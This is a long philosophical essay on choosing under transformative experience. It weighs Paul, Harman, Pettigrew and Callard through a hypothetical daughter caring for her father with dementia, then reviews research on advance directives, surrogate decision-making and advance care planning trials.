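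Paul's argument about ignorance starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows everything that physics and neuroscience can teach about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until she leaves, she doesn't know what seeing red is like or whether it will delight or terrify her, so she has no basis for putting a value on it. Paul thinks people without children are in the same position. Our culture encourages them to decide by imagining what having a child would be like for them, but any value they reach this way is a guess. She concludes that nobody can rationally choose on this basis either to have a child or to remain childless.

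Decision rules designed for ignorance don't solve the problem. The maximin rule, for example, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. It suits a cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who knows roughly how unpleasant chewy seafood is. But it still requires values for the outcomes, which the prospective parent lacks. Even if she listed "delightful" and "dreadful" as separate outcomes, she wouldn't know how intense the delight or dread would be.

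Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that Paul exaggerates how little people can know about parenthood beforehand. Nobody knows in advance whether her baby will sleep well or whether she will become depressed after the birth, but she can handle this ordinary uncertainty by assigning probabilities. Paul's argument requires the stronger claim that nobody can know beforehand what any of the possible outcomes would be like. Harman offers herself as a counterexample. She had sometimes felt like a parent to a sister seven years younger, and she had loved a close friend's baby and watched that friend's daily life. Her own child brought her a new kind of joy, but loving the child felt much as she had imagined.

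*Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) argues more generally that resemblances to familiar experiences give people partial knowledge of a new one, which is often enough to judge how desirable they would find it. Sharadin (2015) also defends the ordinary way of deciding, arguing that people can have reasonable expectations about what an outcome would be like.

Paul allows that people sometimes guess correctly, so she could say that Harman was lucky. Ana, however, can rely on more than luck, because she has known her father all her life and can take a month's leave to live with him. She can't find out in advance what living with him would be like once he no longer knows her. But she has also never gone to the office each morning while her father was forgetting her, so if ignorance prevents her from valuing one option, it also prevents her from valuing the other.

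### Relying on people who have done it

Harman also argues that people can know the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Suppose many people open a mysterious box and all report an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated. They don't seem deluded, and their lives seem more fulfilling than before. It would then be rational to open the box, just as it would be rational to leave it shut if they had all come away miserable. Harman's Cecile, who can't imagine being a parent, can similarly ask parents and childless people what has been good and bad in their lives.

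Paul considers a statistical version of this method. If most parents are better off for having children, and most childless people are worse off for not having them, having a child looks like the better bet. She finds the evidence mixed but, on balance, unfavourable to parenthood. Under this method, Sally should remain childless because of other people's average well-being, even though she has always thought a child would make her happy. Paul finds it bizarre that Sally's own feelings should not matter. Harman doubts that happiness surveys measure what matters, since parenthood might make everyday life less happy but more meaningful. She would rather Cecile asked people who know how parenthood has turned out for others with her personality and in her situation.

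Harman has the stronger argument, because relying on reports doesn't require anyone to ignore her own feelings. Ana can treat the values she would come to have as unknown and adjust their probabilities based on what other carers tell her. Pettigrew's 2014 blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* formalizes this by assigning a probability to each combination of a state of the world and a utility function. According to Burri's (2022) review of Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Paul and Sarah Moss object that people can never adequately predict how such an experience would change their outlook. This is a good reason to distrust a precise 9, but carers' reports could still show Ana that people like her rarely regret moving in.

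Harman admits that this reply goes beyond Paul's narrowest conclusion, which rules out only deciding by thinking about what the experience would be like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become in it. The discovery can be worth having even if the new life turns out to be hard.

This proposal suits someone deciding whether to emigrate for the adventure. It is less useful to Ana, because both her options would teach her something she cannot now imagine. She would also have to decide how much her curiosity should count against her father's need for company. If her curiosity about living with him comes mainly from her love for him, her love is the better reason to go.

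### Present values, later values and later satisfaction

Even if Ana could imagine both lives perfectly, she would still have to decide whose values to judge them by, and the obvious candidate is her present self.

In a post for Oxford University Press, Pettigrew imagines being offered a one-year pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when he turns 80. He loves the place now, so if he considered only his present values, he would pay a lot for the pass. But he expects to care little for Splash Mountain at 80, so the money would be wasted.

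A defender of present values could say that he now values enjoying the rides, and never valued rides he wouldn't enjoy. This reply covers the Disney pass, but not a person who knows she will later have an aim that she doesn't yet care about at all. Derek Parfit complained that theories which derive reasons from desires cannot explain why such future reasons have authority now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit is partly right, because future reasons sometimes do have that authority.

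Letting the later self decide has bad results too. Pettigrew also imagines making an unchangeable will that leaves everything to a health charity working in very poor countries. He expects to move to the political right as he ages, and he abhors the views he may come to hold, so it would be odd to let them determine his will now. Ana also has no single later self to consult, because whether she stayed or moved, her later self would favour the choice she had made. Pettigrew's Cheragh, by contrast, would regret either choice. She knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards above what the novel could meet, so she will wish she hadn't written it if she does, and wish she had if she doesn't.

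Ana could instead compare how satisfied her later selves would be, but this rule favours whatever change would make her easiest to please. The self who moved would give her life a 9 and the self who stayed would give hers a 7, so by this rule Ana should move. By the same rule, the sandwich that left Soares's friend wanting only to stare at a white wall would count as an improvement, as long as nobody disturbed him.

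Pettigrew's blog post suggests that the right judge depends on what is being valued. A ride on Splash Mountain matters only to the self who takes it. A friendship matters to someone throughout her life, including before it begins and after it ends, so every self from now on should have a say. Where people think there is a correct answer, as in politics, they should use their present judgement. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* adds these together. The utility of an outcome is

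U = O + Σ Eₜ + Σ Mₜ,

where O is the objective value the person now sees in it, Eₜ is the value she will see at time t in living a life that contains it, and Mₜ is the value at t of the experiences she is then having.

Ana could use this to sort her reasons into three groups. Her present self would judge whether her father deserves company, the self who sits through the evenings would judge how tedious they are, and all her selves would judge how much it matters to have been with him. But she has to decide which group each reason belongs in, and her selves might disagree about that. If she came to regard her old ambition as a moral failing, she would move her career from the second or third group to the first.

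### Being glad afterwards

People often decide what to do by predicting what they will later be glad they did. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) gives the example of choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She will be glad tomorrow if she works, so she should work. This seems like good reasoning. But a fourteen-year-old might reason in the same way that she should conceive a child now because she will love it and be glad she had it. Harman thinks this is clearly bad reasoning, even though the girl's prediction is correct.

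Harman argues that a woman who had a child at fourteen can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer that her child exists, because she loves the child. The same preference would not have been reasonable at fourteen, before she had a child to love.

Harman therefore rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It requires someone to prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it and be no worse placed to judge. A similar principle may be true of beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter stays the same. But over time someone comes to love different people, and the people she loves change in character, so what she can reasonably prefer changes too.

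Harman's other main example, which is more controversial, concerns parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. They may predict that without it they would come to love the deaf adult their child became and not wish her different. Harman accepts that this later preference would be reasonable, but denies that it is a reason to refuse the implant. She also believes that it is worse to be deaf, which many deaf people reject. Her objection to the principle doesn't depend on that belief, only on denying that the parents ought to prefer leaving their baby deaf.

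One could object that the fourteen-year-old would also be glad if she waited, since she would love a child born later, so the two predictions cancel out. Harman replies that when people expect to be glad either way, they usually conclude that both choices are reasonable, but conceiving at fourteen is not. Comparing how glad someone would be after each choice doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She would be more intensely glad of the child than of having been prudent, because love arouses more passion than prudence. This is a strong objection to choosing Ana's 9 over her 7.

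Expected gladness is still good evidence when nothing defeats it. The example of the paper is a good case because the writer will be glad she worked for the same reason she ought to work, which is that the paper matters more than the film. Harman's partial list of defeaters includes gladness that would be unreasonable, based on misleading evidence, or caused by attachment to someone or by an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

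Ana has to ask what would explain the 9. If the only explanation is that she would have lost touch with the self who enjoyed her work, the 9 is little guide to what to do now. But Ana already loves her father, unlike the fourteen-year-old, who does not yet love a future child. If she would be glad because he was less frightened with her in the house, she has the same reason to care about that today. Easing his fear would count in favour of moving even if she expected to resent the move.

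Ana should put the same question to other carers and, as Harman recommends, ask for the reasons behind their judgements. A carer who says only that she can't imagine having missed those months may be expressing an attachment. One who can say what she gained and lost, and what her life might have been like otherwise, gives Ana better evidence.

### Averaging over one's selves

Pettigrew's book proposes a compromise among one's selves rather than a single judge. Pettigrew regards a person as a group of selves, spread over a lifetime, with different values. The present self has the power to decide, but it decides on behalf of the whole group and will soon pass that power to the next self. It must take the other selves' values into account, though it may give its own a little more weight.

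To find the value of an outcome, he multiplies each self's utility for it by that self's weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to one. The agent then uses her present probabilities to calculate expected utility as usual. Suppose Ana gives her present self a weight of w and the self who would live with the decision the remaining 1 − w. Then

staying = 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w,

moving = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w.

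| Weight on Ana's present self | Staying | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 8 |

The options tie when w is one half. Above that she should stay, and below it she should move.

Her probabilities matter too, because she may not change as she expects. Suppose that after moving she would give it 9 with probability q, and otherwise still give it 4. If her present self has a weight of 0.2, moving scores 4 + 4q, which is more than 6.8 only if q is above 70 per cent. Reports from other carers would be most useful to her in estimating q.

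The calculation also assumes that Ana's selves use the same scale. If the 9 should be a 7, staying scores higher whenever her present self has any weight. She had the same problem with her candidate utility functions, though it may be easier to solve here if she expects some of her preferences to last through the move.

So far Ana has counted only one later self for each option. But if she moves in, she may be glad of it while her father is alive and think differently when she is older and looking for work. Suppose she would rate the move at 9 for three years and at 5 for the next seven. The ten-year average is 6.2, and staying then scores higher at every weight. In his blog post, Pettigrew also takes into account how long someone will hold a value. But counting years may be a poor way to decide about the end of a parent's life, because it gives the most weight to the selves for whom that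 time is furthest in the past.

### Choosing the weights

Following Parfit, Pettigrew argues that people may reasonably give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to them, those who share more of their memories and values. Someone who does this won't abandon her values merely because she could satisfy other values more fully. If Ana thinks she would hardly recognise the self who moved, she could give that self a low weight and stay.

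In the post for Oxford University Press, however, Pettigrew raises an objection to giving distant selves less weight. People who did this would stay close to their present values and never choose a life they expected to change them greatly, even if they thought the new values legitimate. Ana can think the self who moved would be both strange to her and wiser.

Pettigrew suggests that people may also owe something to earlier selves whose sacrifices put them where they are now. Suppose Ana spent her twenties studying at night to qualify for her job, and the self who did so would have given staying 8 and moving 2. If that self has a weight of 0.2 and the present and later selves have 0.4 each, staying scores 6.8 and moving scores 5.6. Without the past self, the two options would tie. But Ana might reasonably think that she has repaid the debt by doing the job for fifteen years.

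Burri objects that rationality, in Pettigrew's theory, requires only that the weights given to a person's different selves sum to one, which doesn't settle what to do. In Burri's example, Fernando is deciding whether to sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity when he retires. He wants to sign, but he knows that in retirement he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should go by his present values, and giving more weight to closer selves supports this.

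Burri then reverses the case, so that Fernanda wants the portraits now and will want to give the money to charity when she retires. Giving more weight to closer selves then favours the portraits, but Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give her retired self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this, since he doesn't claim to have listed every consideration that bears on the weights. But then most of the guidance comes from moral judgements made outside the calculation. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

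I think this objection is correct, and Ana's case strengthens it. Her present self has to choose the weights. If it consults only its own preference for staying, it can pick any weight above one half and claim to have been fair to everyone. It could ask the other selves what weights they would choose, but it would then need weights for their answers. Ana can end this regress only by judging that one of her selves understands something better than another, for instance because the self who moved would have seen what her father is like at night. That judgement gives her a reason to give that self's view more weight, however distant that self is from her present one.

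### Acting for a value one only partly grasps

Ana has been treating the move to her father's house as a single decision that would make her a different woman. Agnes Callard rejects that picture in *Aspiration* (2018). She thinks people often work at changing their values, and that they respond to reasons while they do so. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, philosophers who write about big decisions and transformative experience assume instead that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the change runs its own course.

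Parents are one of Callard's examples. In a review of *Aspiration*, Thomason explains that, on Callard's view, people become parents gradually rather than in one blind leap. They imagine having children, spend time with other people's and learn what they can, though their progress is uneven. They decide to go ahead partway through this process, and they are still learning to value parenthood long after the birth.

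It is hard to say what reason someone has to pursue a value she doesn't yet have. A student might take a music course because she suspects there is more in music than she can hear. If she already valued music fully, she wouldn't need the course, but if she didn't value it at all, she would have no reason to take the course for the sake of the music. Callard says the student acts on a proleptic reason, which combines something that appeals to her as she is now with the value she hopes to grasp. The student can act rationally on such a reason even though she knows her present idea of the value is inadequate. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard distinguishes this kind of pursuit, which she calls aspiration, from ambition. A student who took the course only to improve her grades would be ambitious, since she would be pursuing something she already valued.

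Ana could aspire to care for her father well. At first she might spend Sundays with him because the paid carer needs a rest and she promised her mother. She has also noticed that some people who look after a parent seem to find a closeness in it that she doesn't understand. She could learn to wash him without embarrassing him, and to listen to a story for the tenth time and ask about a different part of it. If she began to see what those people meant, she would have a better idea of what moving in was worth, without having to give it a 9 beforehand by relying on the judgment of a self she had never been.

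This also helps to separate good changes of value from bad ones. Soares's friend did nothing to earn his love of white walls and never came to understand anything about them. If Ana came to rate living with her father at 9 after months of learning how to be with him, she could trace how her rating changed. Her later gladness would then be better evidence than the gladness Harman warns about, though some of it might still come from attachment.

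*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical discussion of Callard's book, accepts that she has identified something real but objects that her aspirants have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them. This seems a fair complaint about a music student who never enjoys a tune. It is less of a problem for Ana, who already likes her father's company and wants more of it. Her love is already part of the appeal of visiting him, so she doesn't need a separate incentive.

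A harder problem is that Ana could also aspire to do her job better, and there may be as much in her work that she has yet to appreciate. Callard can explain how it is rational to pursue either value, but not which one to give up when there isn't time for both. Her account also treats aspiration as learning about a value, which implies that there is something to learn and that an aspirant can get it wrong. If Ana comes to treasure her Sundays, she may have seen something good in them that she used to miss, or she may only have got used to them. If she could point out something about those afternoons to her brother that he then saw for himself, that would be some evidence that she had learned.

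## Deciding for a loved one by wishes stated in advance

If Ana's father catches pneumonia in two years, a doctor may ask her whether to treat it or only keep him comfortable. By then he may not understand the question. Ana has been asking which of her own selves should judge her life, but this decision concerns his life, so his values should presumably guide it. He can still say what they are, and writing them down now would fix them before the case arises. Enough people have tried this for researchers to study how well it works.

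An advance directive is an instruction someone leaves for medical decisions he may later be unable to make. He may use it only to name a surrogate to decide for him. If he also states which treatments he would want, people usually call it a living will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives two examples. One person asks doctors not to prolong his life in a persistent vegetative state, and another says he is a fighter and wants treatment to continue no matter what.

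On the standard legal view, a surrogate follows the patient's advance directive if there is one. If there isn't, she uses substituted judgement, working out what the patient would choose in these circumstances if he could. She turns to his best interests, meaning what would be good for him, only if she knows too little about his values or he was never able to make such decisions. This order is based on respect for autonomy. Doctors defer to a competent patient even when they disagree with him, so on this view they should also defer to him after he loses the ability to choose.

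A directive about pneumonia helps Ana only if her father has decided whether he would want it treated. Substituted judgement requires less, because his values may imply an answer he never gave, just as a rule can determine a number nobody has calculated. The best-interests standard doesn't require him to have decided anything. Courts have usually understood best interests generically, as comfort, freedom from pain and recovery, but a surrogate who knew that a patient loved painting could count painting among his interests.

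### Margo's directive

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, had got to know. Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, recounts that Firlik found her severely incapacitated but happier than almost anyone he had met. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing everything except palliative care if she developed dementia, partly because she thought a worthwhile life required self-awareness. If she then caught pneumonia, antibiotics would let her go on living as happily as before.

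Dworkin thought Margo's surrogate should follow her directive. He distinguished experiential interests, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are interests in what one values coming about. A woman who loved dolls as a child has no experiential interest in playing with them now if she would no longer enjoy it. But a sailor who cared about his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and Dworkin thought it made sense to preserve the boat for his sake even after his death. In the same way, Margo still has a critical interest in avoiding what she saw as the indignity of dementia, though she no longer understands it. Dworkin also held that she has lost the capacity for autonomy, which he defined as the ability to act out of genuine preference, character, conviction or a sense of self. In his view, her enjoyment of her days therefore cannot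 overrule the choice she made while she had that capacity.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser sided with the present Margo. She had argued in 1986 that a surrogate decides how the patient's life will go from now on and can do nothing to improve the patient's past. She also objected that Margo did not know what living with dementia would be like when she signed her directive. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* replies that people often make decisions without knowing how they will turn out, and that disregarding Margo's for that reason would be paternalistic. The reply is right about most decisions, but Margo's ignorance is a stronger reason for caution. People who accept a job without knowing what it is like can leave once they find out, whereas dementia has taken away the understanding Margo would need to revoke her directive.

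Dresser also argued that someone whose psychology changes drastically may no longer be the same individual. If so, the woman who signed would be deciding how doctors treat somebody else. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accepted in 1990 that this would be wrong if the later individual was still a person. If she was not, they thought the earlier person had something like a property right over her successor, as people have some say over what happens to their corpses. This is hard to accept because the successor, unlike a corpse, can be happy or frightened.

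In 1999, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska pointed out that Dworkin's definition of autonomy combines two abilities, having values and putting them into practice. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still care about her family or believe in helping others, but be too confused to know how. Dworkin would let her earlier wishes decide, while Jaworska thinks her present values should decide and her surrogate should help her act on them. In 2004, Seana Shiffrin required even less of the patient, arguing that respect for autonomy protects anyone who can make choices and exercise a will, even if those choices aren't based on values.

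On Jaworska's view, Ana would look for signs that her father still has values. Suppose he used to say he would rather die than have someone wash him. He now accepts help without complaint, and he is upset for days after he forgets his son's birthday. His distress suggests that he still values being a good father, not just that he enjoys company. On Jaworska's view, this would be a strong reason to treat his pneumonia. On Dworkin's, it would not count against his earlier wish if he could no longer run his life according to his own values.

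Jaworska has also argued that a patient who can no longer value anything may still have interests that outweigh her earlier ones. Margo's earlier self had a serious interest in the shape of her life, but a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life, while her present self would lose everything without treatment. Jeff McMahan thinks that people have less reason to care about selves to whom they have weaker psychological ties, but he still gave priority to the earlier self, partly because he doubted that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in living on. The case for treating Margo seems stronger, since the happiness Firlik described is evidence that she has a good deal to lose.

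All of them could agree about what Margo once wanted and what she enjoys now, and still disagree about whether to follow her earlier wishes, even if a directive stated them clearly.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

If Ana's father leaves no directive, she will have to use substituted judgement. Researchers cannot ask patients who have lost capacity what they would have wanted, so they test surrogates on imaginary cases. A patient who is still competent says which treatments he would want in each case, and his surrogate independently predicts his answers. In one case, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine.

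David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 such studies in 2006. Their review covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). More than 90 per cent of the scenarios involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment. Surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68 per cent of the time, as *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than legally assigned next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not significantly improve accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a similar median accuracy, 71 per cent, in studies of scenarios involving dementia or other cognitive impairment.

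Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, surrogates know the patient's wish in a proportion k of cases and guess in the rest, with an even chance of being right. Their accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2. On this simple model, surrogates who are right 68 per cent of the time know the patient's wish in only 36 per cent of cases.

But surrogates would also be right 68 per cent of the time if patients had a settled wish in only 36 per cent of cases, their surrogates knew all of those wishes, and the patients answered the other questions at random. The surrogates would then be wrong only where the patient had no settled wish. The truth probably lies somewhere in between, so a wrong prediction may mean either that the surrogate did not know the patient's wish or that the patient did not have one. The accuracy figure alone cannot show how often each happens.

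If a patient has a wish about treatment, a written directive ought to help a surrogate predict it. Ditto and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Advance directives as acts of communication* with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses and children. The surrogates predicted whether the patients would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine illnesses. A control group had no directive. The other surrogates first read one the patient had completed, about either specific scenarios or the patient's general values, and half of these pairs also discussed it. None of the four combinations significantly improved accuracy for any illness or treatment.

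A directive about scenarios resembles a list of outcomes with a verdict on each, while a directive about values resembles a rule for reaching new verdicts. Neither helped. The list may not have matched the cases in the test, and a surrogate may read a rule such as "no treatment without dignity" differently from the person who wrote it. Some small studies are more encouraging. In Daniel Sulmasy's 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate. But families who have such discussions may already understand one another better, a problem Ditto's team avoided by assigning the discussions at random.

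When the patient had not already written a directive, talking did make some of Ditto's surrogates feel more comfortable and feel that they understood the patient better. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), on what older adults know about their partners' wishes, similarly reports that discussion seems to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, but no more accurate. Ana should therefore be wary of how sure she feels after one good talk with her father.

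Surrogates' own attitudes may also affect their predictions. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed in following their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own wishes. It suggests that differences in attitudes to risk may explain some of their errors. If Ana would accept a painful operation for a small chance of recovery, she may assume that her father would too.

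If a computer predicted a patient's wishes from data about many patients, Ana's fears would not affect the prediction. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported using such a tool. The other five would not use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. The tool might help when a family doesn't know the patient's wishes. But if Ana's father had never formed a wish about pneumonia, it could show her only what people like him tend to say.

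### Whether a wish lasts

Asking the same patient more than once can help separate these explanations. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) observed that policies promoting directives assume that patients' choices stay the same even when their health changes. Earlier reviews mostly supported this assumption, but they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

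Murali, Poco and Malhotra's *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (2025) reviews 25 more recent studies with 5,711 patients. Researchers asked the patients two to seven times about life-sustaining treatment, where they wanted to die, or whether they cared more about living longer or living comfortably. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their answer. General goals were no more stable than wishes about particular treatments, so a directive that states only broad goals would not avoid the problem.

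Among the 15 studies that Murali and colleagues rated as good, each additional round of questions went with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed their answers. Part of this rise comes from counting patients as unstable if they changed even once. If patients had a 10 per cent chance of changing their answer each time they were asked again, 10 per cent would change in a study with two rounds and 47 per cent in a study with seven, even though their wishes were equally stable in both. The review is good evidence that many patients change their answers at some point, but it doesn't show that on any given day most of them would reject what they had written.

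Patients may also change their answers without changing their values. Suppose a woman wants aggressive treatment while she believes her cancer is curable, and asks for comfort once she learns that it isn't. She may have wanted aggressive treatment all along only if it could cure her. Several studies in the review linked changes in patients' wishes to how well they understood their prognosis, which fits this explanation. Others linked the changes to depression, distress or hopelessness. When someone stops wanting treatment while depressed, it is harder to tell whether she has seen something clearly or lost sight of something she still values. In a study outside the review, researchers asked dying patients every 12 hours about their will to live, which rose and fell with their health and mood.

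Patients who had no clear preference at the start were the most likely to change their minds about where to die, and those who wanted to die at home were the least likely. This is consistent with some people having a settled wish and others forming one during their illness.

A healthy person could anticipate some changes in their wishes. Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning*, report that people often cannot imagine coping with a disability and say they would refuse aggressive treatment if they had it. Once they live with it, many are willing to accept even invasive treatment with limited benefits. Ana's father, who can still make his own tea, may be too pessimistic about a life in which someone makes it for him. Other people change in the opposite direction, giving up a longer life for comfort.

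### Conversations in a Melbourne hospital

The results so far are discouraging, but directives aim to get patients the care they want, and a doctor can follow a written wish without predicting anything. *The impact of advance care planning on end of life care* (Detering, Hancock and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial that measured more directly whether patients got the care they wanted. The trial enrolled 309 patients aged 80 or over at a hospital in Melbourne. Half received the usual care. The other half were also offered a talk with a trained nurse or other health worker about their values, future treatment and choice of surrogate. These talks typically took an hour in all, and families joined most of them. The staff then filed the patients' wishes where doctors would find them.

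Within six months, 56 patients had died. Doctors had known and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who died in the planning group, compared with 8 of the 27 in the other group. Bereaved relatives in the planning group also had fewer symptoms of stress, anxiety and depression.

Doctors knew the wishes of 36 of these patients and followed them in 33 cases. They therefore knew the wishes of at most 11 of the 27 patients in the group without planning. Planning seems to have worked mainly by making wishes known, which is valuable when a family would otherwise have to guess. But the trial took place in one hospital, and the result depends on 56 deaths. The two researchers who judged whether doctors had followed each patient's wishes also led the planning programme. The trial excluded 368 people because they were not competent, so we can learn little from it about people who start planning after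 dementia has advanced.

The conversations may have helped some patients form wishes as well as record them. When the patients enrolled, 114 of the 154 in the planning group said they would want life-prolonging treatment. Later, 108 of them expressed wishes or chose a surrogate in the planning talks, and only 3 of these wanted such treatment whatever the outcome. Another 39 wanted it if the doctor expected a good outcome, 39 refused it, 25 left the decision to a doctor or surrogate, and 2 were undecided. Some patients probably had a conditional wish from the start, which a yes or no could not express. Others may have formed one while they talked. The trial's data do not distinguish these two groups, but the talks were useful to both.

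### Preparing for the decision instead of making it

Sudore and Fried drew a more radical conclusion from the weaknesses of directives, arguing that the main aim of planning should be to prepare patients and surrogates to make decisions when they arise, not to make them in advance. One of their examples is a man with lung cancer who has refused mechanical ventilation. If he then has acute heart failure, a short time on a ventilator could treat it successfully. His refusal was sensible for the illness he had in mind, but following it here might defeat its purpose.

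Sudore and Fried recommend three steps. The patient first chooses a surrogate and makes sure that she is willing. He then explains what matters to him, starting from illnesses he has seen or been through, and returns to the subject as his health changes. Finally, he says how far his surrogate may depart from his stated wishes. Most patients want to allow some leeway, and surrogates without it can feel guilty when they cannot keep a promise, such as letting someone die at home. Sudore and Fried would still use directives as one piece of information among several, and they accept that detailed instructions may suit people whose wishes have long been consistent.

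The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American president, took a similar view. It supported naming a surrogate and talking about future care, but held that no legal document could replace wise and loving choices by people who know the actual situation.

This proposal gives up some protection. A patient who distrusts his family may want a document because it limits what they can do, and leeway would let a tired daughter mistake her own needs for his. Sudore and Fried partly deal with this by having the clinician ask whether the surrogate must never change certain decisions. The patient can then fix the few things he is sure about and leave the rest open.

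### The dispute over advance care planning

Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, argued that advance care planning had failed, though the idea behind it was reasonable. They cited a review of 80 earlier reviews that found no evidence that planning influenced decisions at the end of life or made patients more likely to get care that matched their goals. Five large trials published in 2020 and 2021 also found no meaningful difference in whether care matched patients' goals, in quality of life or in the use of health services. The largest involved 12,479 residents of 360 nursing homes. Another, reported by Korfage, Carreras and colleagues (2020) in *Advance care planning in patients with advanced cancer*, covered 1,117 patients in six countries.

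Morrison and colleagues explain the failure by listing eight conditions that must all hold. The patient must know what he would want in imagined situations, clinicians must draw this out of him, and someone must record it. When he loses capacity, his directive or surrogate must be available. The surrogate must decide as he would have done, and clinicians must read the directive and discuss it with her. His wishes must not have changed, and doctors must honour them. Finally, the health system must provide the care. If each condition held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all eight would hold only 43 per cent of the time.

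Better filing or more nurses could fix several of these problems, but not the first. If a patient does not know what he would want, even an efficient hospital will carry out an instruction that never expressed a settled wish.

Defenders of planning say that it is necessary for good care but not enough on its own. Rebecca Sudore, Susan Hickman and Anne Walling published a response to the 2021 article, and the geriatrics podcast GeriPal, which hosted both sides, noted how much the two sides agreed on. Morrison and colleagues want people to name a trusted surrogate early and clinicians to get better at helping families with decisions when they arise. Sudore and Fried had proposed something similar eleven years earlier. The two sides still disagree about whether talks held long before a decision are worthwhile. Morrison and colleagues think these talks take resources from other care and can even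 prevent later conversations. They say that during the COVID-19 pandemic, overwhelmed hospitals made decisions from written documents without discussing them with patients or surrogates.

The disagreement is also about what counts as success. *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* (2024) reports a trial with 426 pairs of patients and surrogates. Pairs who took part in planning agreed more about the patient's goals, and the patients felt less conflicted about their decisions. Bereaved surrogates were less anxious, though no less depressed or traumatised. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* (2025) reviews a trial with families of nursing home residents who had advanced dementia. A decision aid made no difference to agreement on the main goal of care after three months, but a difference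 had appeared by nine months or the resident's death.

Such results support planning as a way to prepare for later decisions. They give less support to the claim that a person can settle his treatment in advance, because a patient can change his mind after he and a loved one have agreed on a goal. But agreement and less anxiety still benefit a family that will have to decide anyway.

### What Ana can ask her father now

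Suppose Ana's father says he never wants to live in a care home. Ana is surprised, because she would have predicted that he wouldn't mind. He may have held this view for years without mentioning it. If so, his wish was already definite, and Ana only had to ask him to learn it.

He may instead give a different answer next month. If he welcomes the idea of a care home after each fall and rejects it once his bruises fade, Ana could ask whether he wants company only when he feels unsafe. Such a conditional wish might explain all his answers and stay the same for years. If no condition explains them, his wish is unstable, and recording his latest answer would make it look more settled than it is.

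Or he may never have formed a wish. He may only be repeating what he said ten years ago after visiting a friend in a grim care home. In that case Ana could not have predicted his answer, however skilled she was, because he had no view about the homes near her flat. She could take him to see two of them and ask him afterwards what he liked and what frightened him. He might form a view that day, and it would be worth more than a remark about a place he will never live in. He can do this only while he still understands what he is choosing, so asking him soon matters more than getting the wording of a document right.

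Ana could also ask him the questions Sudore and Fried suggest about leeway. What should she do if caring for him at home becomes too hard? Is there anything she must never agree to, whatever the doctors recommend? If he answers the second question the same way over several months, she has good reason to write his answer down and treat it as binding, at least until he shows he has come to value something else.

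His answers cannot settle whether she should move in with him. A directive covers his treatment, and he has no authority to decide whether she gives up her career. But if he says he would hate to be the reason she left her job, she learns something important about what her moving in would mean to him.

A surrogate can still prepare if a loved one loses capacity before they talk about his wishes. *Advance care planning by proxy for residential aged care facility residents* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 21 relatives and other proxies talked with staff about the lives of 20 residents who could no longer make medical decisions. The proxies felt less conflicted afterwards, but the study had no control group, so some of them might have felt better without these conversations. Talking about a resident's life gives a surrogate something to reason from, even if the resident never said what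 he would want.

He may also listen to all her questions and tell her he trusts her to decide, much as many of the patients in Melbourne did. Ana would no longer have to guess what he would have said about pneumonia, but she would have to work out what to do from what he has cared about, what he seems to care about now, and the decisions she has already made for him.

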